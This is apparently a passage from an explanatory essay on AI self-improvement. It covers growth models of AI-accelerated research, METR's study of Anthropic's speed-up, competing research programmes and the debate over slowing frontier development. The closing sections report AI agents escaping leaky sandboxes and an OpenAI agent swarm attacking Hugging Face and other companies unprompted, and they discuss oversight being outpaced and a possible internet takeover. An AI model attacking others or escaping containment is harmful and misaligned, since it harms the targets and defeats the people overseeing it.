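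An evaluator can call one edit an improvement if the standard stays fixed while they compare the versions before and after it. To claim that a system has improved over a hundred edits, the evaluator must be able to apply the same standard to the first and last versions. That standard can be outside the system. Perrier observes that for ordinary software, outside records already establish which programs are later versions of others, and developers can store the original tests in the same way.

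A system that needs a fixed standard can still change how it learns, just as a student can change all her study methods and still sit the same exam. Charles Wang and colleagues take a similar position on their two gates, which must either stay fixed or allow only edits to themselves that preserve the limit on capacity. They acknowledge that whatever protects the gates also needs protection, and do not claim to have solved this problem.

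Perrier proves his results for an algebraic model of systems that can edit everything they use to identify themselves. He says the Darwin Gödel Machine still has a fixed part.

### The proposed introspection threshold

Jiang Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system needs detailed knowledge of its own workings to keep improving without outside help. They draw on von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, which carry descriptions of themselves. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes to itself.

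A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene makes it possible to construct a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version. A program of this kind can provably reach any other program through a series of edits. There is also a proof that a self-contained program that can make any chosen edit to itself must contain a description from which it can rebuild itself.

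The threshold is a conjecture, and the proofs do not show that crossing it would lead to lasting improvement. Rice's theorem implies that even a program that could turn itself into any other program would have no general way to tell which programs were better.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In one experiment that Jiang Zhang and colleagues review, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict that behaviour did. In another, models had no advantage in predicting their own judgements of grammar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", with partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

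Evolution is a counterexample to a broad version of the conjecture, since bacteria became better adapted without simulating themselves. Jiang Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the system to compute its own edits. The hyperagents chose their own edits and improved, although the language model inside them could not inspect its own weights. But they depended on outside tests, so they don't refute a claim about systems that improve alone. A company that keeps supplying new tests and training data may never need a system that crosses the threshold.

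## Whether AI that helps to build AI speeds up its own progress

A company can keep improving its AI even if none of its programs can improve itself. Its researchers use the current model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for a new model, which then helps them build the next one. The first model's weights can stay frozen throughout, because the improvement happens in a research process made up of people, models and computers.

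People who look at self-improvement this way consider it a route to more capable AI, not part of intelligence itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is roughly a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The other three are scaling up existing systems, finding a new kind of design, and combining many agents into a collective. Legg and Hutter are among the co-authors, and the top of the paper's scale is Universal AI, the theory behind AIXI, an agent that never rewrites itself.

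Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened. He doesn't count people as an exception, because parents don't design their children's brains.

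Weak recursion can still be fast. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project almost instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. The project then takes about a tenth of the time. If people's share falls to 1%, it takes about a hundredth. Research could therefore speed up greatly while people still made every important decision.

### When progress speeds itself up

Whether progress accelerates depends on how much extra research effort helps and how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose AI does the research, so that doubling *A* doubles the research effort. Then:

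percentage growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^*x* × *A*^(−*y*) = *A*^(*x* − *y*)

- *x* is the return to research effort. If *x* is 0.8, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 74%.
- *y* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *y* is 0.6, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate that a given effort can produce by 34%.

With these two values, the growth rate rises by about 15% each time *A* doubles, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(*y* − *x*) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

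| *x* − *y* | Each doubling time is multiplied by | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 20.2 years |

When *x* − *y* is 0.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Nothing real grows to infinity, and Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems some friction usually slows growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when growth would slow in automated AI research.

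When *x* − *y* is −0.2, AI contributes to every doubling, but progress still slows because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that research will keep accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of this problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 post for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The model covers how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

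Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If the number of computers stays fixed, doubling *A* raises effort by a factor of only √2, which has the same effect as halving *x*. In the example, *x* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and *x* − *y* falls from 0.2 to −0.2. Progress would therefore get slower and slower, even though the AI and the ideas left to find are the same.

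Better models can also bring in money to buy more computers. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But the combined growth rate can rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grows any faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

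### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it.

Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of her time writing code, and AI does 80% of that work. She saves 24% of her time, so she can work about 1.3 times as fast. If she spends the saved time checking the AI's code, her research goes no faster.

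Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to use the amount of code to estimate the speed-up. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and every economic model he considered then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. In a simple model where coding and all other work matter equally, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has only quadrupled and research output has only doubled.

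Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

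Experimental evidence also suggests that people misjudge their own speed. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with early-2025 AI tools and others without. They thought AI was making them faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. In a follow-up, METR (2026) judged that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but could not say how much more. Many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. If those developers benefited most from AI, leaving them out would make it look less useful than it was.

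Google DeepMind has a smaller but more direct measurement from AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in May 2025. Engineers give AlphaEvolve a program and a test, Gemini models propose changes, and the system builds on the changes that score best. Genewein and colleagues mention its faster methods for multiplying matrices and its improvements to chip circuits. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve also made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. This is real feedback, since Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and each would probably be harder to find than the last.

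### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's research as a whole. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

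The researchers had unusually good access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could remove any confidential information from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

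The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

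The result is quite sensitive to the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

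The figure also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there was one jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change in pace, so the best evidence against that argument comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

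### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for attributing so much of the current acceleration to AI.

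Anthropic employees told METR that AI speeds up the company's research mostly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

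This is weak recursion in Ball's sense, and Hyperdimensional also treats METR's study as good evidence of it. Ball sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, partly because METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", which he suspects people specified. But METR used those tasks to compare the models, so the phrase doesn't show who directed the research that produced the models. The interviews are much better evidence for his conclusion.

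Anthropic's own assessment had been slightly lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but did not yet say it had doubled the speed. METR also reviewed a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

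The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, uses it as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold if its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR, but she did not work on the study or see the unredacted version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so a company's duties should probably not depend on it.

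On the day METR published its study, McCandlish said he had reached many of the same conclusions. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to the policy.

### Other explanations for a faster pace

Progress can also appear to accelerate because the comparison period was unusually slow. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

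Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a little over halfway through METR's comparison period. If its pace was 1 for the first eleven months of that period and 2.5 for the last eight, the average would be about 1.6. A pace that then stayed at 2.5 would look like an acceleration by a factor of 1.5, even though it had not changed since February 2025. This example ignores the single jump, which would raise the earlier average and make the apparent acceleration smaller. A new method invented by people could therefore explain part of METR's result, but probably not all of it.

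The index may also exaggerate progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. As in Woodrow's practice experiment, a one-point gain may also represent more improvement in some parts of the scale than in others. But METR thinks that AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

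David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were sceptical when the study came out. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes the critics' two complaints: a lack of empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and the role of spending on computers, which is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. He adds that METR ruled out only training compute. Anthropic also uses computers to run the models that write its code, design experiments and generate training data, and every leading company has greatly expanded this kind of computing since the comparison period.

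AI could still be responsible for the speedup despite this second objection, because a company gets more work out of a model by running more copies of it, and the computing cost is what it pays for that work. But the objection does affect whether the speedup can continue. If Anthropic doubled its pace by spending five times as much on running its models, it might have to raise its spending fivefold again for the next doubling, and it could run out of money while it still had ideas to try.

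The redactions are a harder problem, because they prevent outsiders from checking the evidence. METR's researchers may well have good reasons for their conclusions. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. People who change their minds after seeing detailed evidence are more credible than people who find what they expected. But METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

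### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her argument has three steps:

1. **Algorithms have to supply all the extra progress.** A model's capability depends on both the amount of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. If growth in training compute has not sped up, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
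2. **Researchers also need computers for experiments.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so doubling research output with the same computers takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, Cotra thinks the required speed-up in labour may be about tenfold.

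Genewein and colleagues' growth figures give a similar result for the first step. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, or about 11-fold in total. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two years of growth, about 127-fold, into one. Hardware would still contribute only 3.75-fold (1.5 × 2.5), so algorithms would have to become about 34 times as efficient in a year, a gain that would take 3.2 years at the old rate.

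The second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computers matter equally. Tripling research output would take 4.8 times the labour if labour counted for 70% instead of half, and 39 times if it counted for 30%. Cotra points out that her tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported, but both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement only weakly supports either one.

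The same reasoning can also support the claim that the doubling is smaller than it looks. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Someone who does not believe in a tenfold gain in labour could conclude that the benchmarks exaggerate Anthropic's progress, or that AI caused less of it than METR thinks. Cotra instead accepts the doubling and concludes that the gain in labour is real.

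### What happens if the gains compound

Cotra writes in the subtitle of her essay that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation, which is not her model, shows how the time could be so short. Suppose Anthropic takes 12 months to make progress that would have taken two years at the old rate, and the pace doubles after each block of progress of that size. The second block takes 6 months, the third takes 3 months, and all the blocks after the first take 12 months in total. If the pace rises by only 10% after each block, the second takes 10.9 months and all the blocks after the first take ten years in total.

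One measurement of a doubled pace cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, or even whether *x* − *y* is positive. If a company suddenly gives AI a large share of its research, its total research effort jumps and progress speeds up. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI improves, the pace will then gradually fall.

thezvi quotes another extrapolation, in which Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and nearly all of it might be automated by the end of that year. But researchers probably hand over the easiest work first, so going from 26% to 50% may be harder than going from 1% to 26%. The last few per cent may include deciding which problems are worth studying, and people would then still limit the speed of the whole process.

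METR saw no evidence that a lack of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several of these bottlenecks.

A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning research projects to its newest model or an older one. Developers who refuse to work without AI could take part, because both groups would have it. The company would have direct evidence that its progress was compounding if each new generation shortened projects by a larger factor than the last, and the resulting discoveries made the next generation arrive sooner.

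## Which capacities to build first

People who agree on what intelligence is can still disagree about what to build next. Five research programmes each put a different capacity first and expect it to make the others easier to build.

| Programme | What to build first | Where the rest comes from | View of intelligence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | An agent that never stops learning from the results of its actions | The agent's own experience | Adaptation, measured by reward |
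| World models | A network that predicts how the world behaves | Planning with the predictions, plus a little practice | Speed of adaptation |
| AI-generating algorithms | An automatic search for better learners | The search | Learning how to learn |
| Self-directed learning | An agent that monitors and plans its own learning | The agent's choices about what to learn and how | Adaptation that includes revising how one learns |
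| Automated research | An AI that can do AI research | The AI's discoveries | Competence at one especially useful job |

### Learning by acting or by watching

Silver and Sutton (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025) put learning from experience first because they think useful human data is running out. Language models have already learned from much of the best text, and existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has discovered. An agent that acts can keep producing new data, and the data improves as the agent does. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs, and earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

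Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in one continuous stream lasting years, with rewards based on measured results. A person rating fitness advice can reward only advice that already sounds right to her, but an agent that tracks a user's heart rate and sleep for months could discover that odd-sounding advice works. The user would state a goal, a neural network would translate it into a mixture of measurements, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the mixture over time.

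This fits Legg and Hutter's picture of an agent that collects reward, but Silver and Sutton expect the agent to succeed by adapting. They also count adaptation in context as learning, so they don't require the agent to change its weights.

So far, learning from experience has worked best where a computer can easily check results, as in mathematics, programming and games. Agents still mostly lack long streams of experience to learn from. Feedback can also be slow. A drug trial, for example, takes years however clever the agent is. Silver and Sutton think this delay might usefully limit how fast AI can improve itself.

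LeCun and his co-authors want a system to learn a great deal by watching before it acts. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system adapts quickly if it already has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. It can learn one by self-supervision, in which the training software hides part of a recording and the network predicts the hidden part, so nobody has to label the data. They want it to predict a compact description of a scene instead of every pixel. When a ball flies past a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, but a robot only needs to predict the ball's path to catch it. The robot can also use the model to simulate actions, including those for a task it has never practised.

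Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which LeCun worked on, learned almost entirely by watching. It trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data, although the movements were simple.

Goldfeder and colleagues also think language models are poorly suited to long tasks, because they write one token at a time and their errors accumulate. If each step has an independent chance *e* of a fatal error, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, this is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. But a model that catches and repairs nine in ten of these errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing 500 steps to 61%. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter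 suggests that current models can recover from many of their mistakes. It provides little evidence about robots, which LeCun cares about more.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to have world models and to correct them through experience. The two programmes differ mainly in how much they expect a system to learn by watching.

### Who designs the learner

Researchers in both programmes still design the learner themselves. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls this the "manual AI approach", in which people discover the components of intelligence and then fit them together. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would search automatically for network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. His precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence without anyone needing to understand it. Clune thinks that both approaches are worth pursuing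 and that either could produce general AI first.

The search for learning algorithms has gone well, producing the learned rules Disco57 and Disco103. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, both of which Clune worked on, search for better agent code. But the hyperagents practised only on fixed tasks, and their progress levelled off.

Software that invents new environments might have kept them improving. Clune also worked on Genie, a 2024 Google DeepMind model that turns a picture into a simple playable world. The world models that LeCun wants for planning could also supply training tasks for Clune's programme. However, the experiments have mostly advanced one of the three searches at a time, so they do not show whether all three together would produce a general learner.

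Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, would give the agent itself more control over its learning. Metacognition usually means thinking about one's own thinking, and they divide the version that agents need into three parts:

- **Knowledge.** The agent estimates what it can do, what a task requires and which ways of learning might help.
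- **Planning.** It chooses what to learn next and how.
- **Evaluation.** It checks whether its learning is going well and revises the plan.

Some researchers argue that a fixed learning loop designed by people eventually stops working, either because the tasks change or because the agent becomes too capable for it. For example, in a 2022 method called STaR, a model attempts problems with known answers and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This works for arithmetic but not for tasks without an answer key. A fixed checker can also fail when the agent's work becomes too sophisticated for it to judge.

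Liu and van der Schaar cite Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft. It chose its own next task, saved each new skill as a short program, and did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. This is evidence for letting an agent choose what to learn. But Voyager always learned in the same way, so its success is not evidence for letting an agent revise how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar say that few systems, if any, can do that, and that their claim still needs rigorous tests.

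Later systems have done a little of this. Hyperagents kept notes on what had worked, and Amazon's training system revised its own search policy. Neither experiment measured how much the self-monitoring contributed. Liu and van der Schaar suggest comparing an agent's choices with the alternatives it had. For example, an agent that raises its score by 2 points with an hour of algebra practice has planned badly if an hour of geometry would have raised it by 6.

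### Automating the search for missing capacities

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This approach is attractive because nobody has to know beforehand which capacity is missing. If general AI needs continual learning or a better world model, an AI that can run thousands of research projects may discover this sooner than people would. The automated researcher mainly has to be good at programming, running experiments and judging the results, and doesn't have to be general itself.

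METR's study of the speed-up at Anthropic is the best evidence for this programme so far. But the AI there mostly assisted people, so the study does not show that an automated researcher would work.

The programme may also depend on the capacities it is supposed to discover. A researcher six months into a project draws on what she learned from dozens of failed experiments. An AI that cannot retain such lessons may be slow to invent continual learning, unless it can work around its poor memory.

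### Bottlenecks and substitutes

Whether such workarounds are good enough matters for all five programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for publishing a full profile of abilities partly because one very weak ability can hold back the rest. Suppose a job requires planning, memory and skill with tools, and fails if any of them fails. If planning works 90% of the time, memory 20% and tool use 90%, independently of one another, the agent succeeds in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 16%, of its attempts. Making planning and tool use perfect would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the reliability of memory would raise it to 32%.

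The weakest capacity isn't always the best one to work on first. Raising memory by ten percentage points would add 8.1 points to the agent's success rate, while raising planning by ten would add 1.8. Improving memory first is better only if it takes less than 4.5 times as much effort as the same improvement in planning.

Developers may also be able to use a strength to make up for a weakness. If the same agent writes notes and searches them well, it might recover the information in 70% of the cases where it forgets. Its memory would then work 76% of the time and its overall success rate would rise to 62%, although it would still learn nothing permanently.

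Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support both arguments. Poor memory was a bottleneck under the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter removed it without changing the weights. This suggests that for software work with clear feedback, a company can make a lot of progress before it solves continual learning.

Substitution is harder when the missing knowledge is difficult to write down or the agent has no time to look it up, as when a robot is about to drop a cup. The capacity that most limits an agent also depends on its job. A chatbot that answers isolated questions may hardly need long-term memory, but an assistant that works with the same family for years needs it badly. There may therefore be no single capacity that every developer should build first.

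### The case for holding self-improvement back

Some people think developers should delay automated self-improvement even if it is the fastest route. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI that builds better AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Amodei wrote the essay after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

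Oversight could fall behind if AI speeds up the development of new models. Suppose evaluators need six months to study each model and can study only one at a time. They can keep up with a company that finishes a model every six months, but if AI cuts that interval to three months, the company finishes eight models in two years while the evaluators finish studying only four. Slowing development would help the evaluators catch up, and so would using AI to speed up the evaluations, if they could trust that AI.

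Amodei does not want to stop training models. He proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

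He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), security, testing and research into how models work inside (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies made a more limited request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary. thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still sign, because such tools take time to build. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence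 Research Institute objected that the letter was too mild, and that security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement began in earnest.

The signatories say that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 units of benefit if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both slow down than if both race. An agreement could solve this, but only if each company can check that the other is complying. Providing that check is one purpose of Amodei's evaluators.

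### The replies

LeCun denies that there is much to fear from AI, and calls Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He told a meeting in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also blamed the rogue-agent incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Better sandboxes would probably have prevented those attacks, but the leaks don't explain why the agents attacked other companies once they got out. Gradual progress can also outpace oversight if the evaluators are slow enough.

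Other critics distrust the people calling for restraint. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes David Sacks, who says companies that fear superintelligence can simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, compares the proposed coordination to a cartel. Sacks is partly right, since OpenAI paused training on its own for about two weeks, but competition makes a long pause much harder. Gomez identifies a real danger, because leading companies could write safety rules that keep out smaller rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts self-regulation but accepts that an unrestrained race is dangerous. The danger could be real even if the companies warning of it are self-interested, though their self-interest is a reason to have someone else write the rules.

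National rivalry is a further obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. If only one country slows down, it may lose its lead without making the world much safer. This objection is stronger against a long pause by one country than against preparing an agreement that both countries could verify.

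People who want to limit AI must also define what they are limiting. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's plan to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A separate bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new department sets safety rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account.

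The pause would also affect much more than automated research. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune them during the pause. An assistant above that threshold could not update its weights to learn a customer's business, even if it could not design a successor. Saving notes might still be legal, depending on whether a court considered them part of the system.

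A narrower rule could let an assistant learn its job while restricting AI that designs or trains new models. But the two would be hard to separate if the assistant's job was AI research, because what it learned from one customer's experiments could help it build its successor. Neither bill had become law by November. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new chance to pass limits when they take control of Congress in 2027, but says they will probably find it difficult. Until then, safety audits remain voluntary under the accord that Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed in September.
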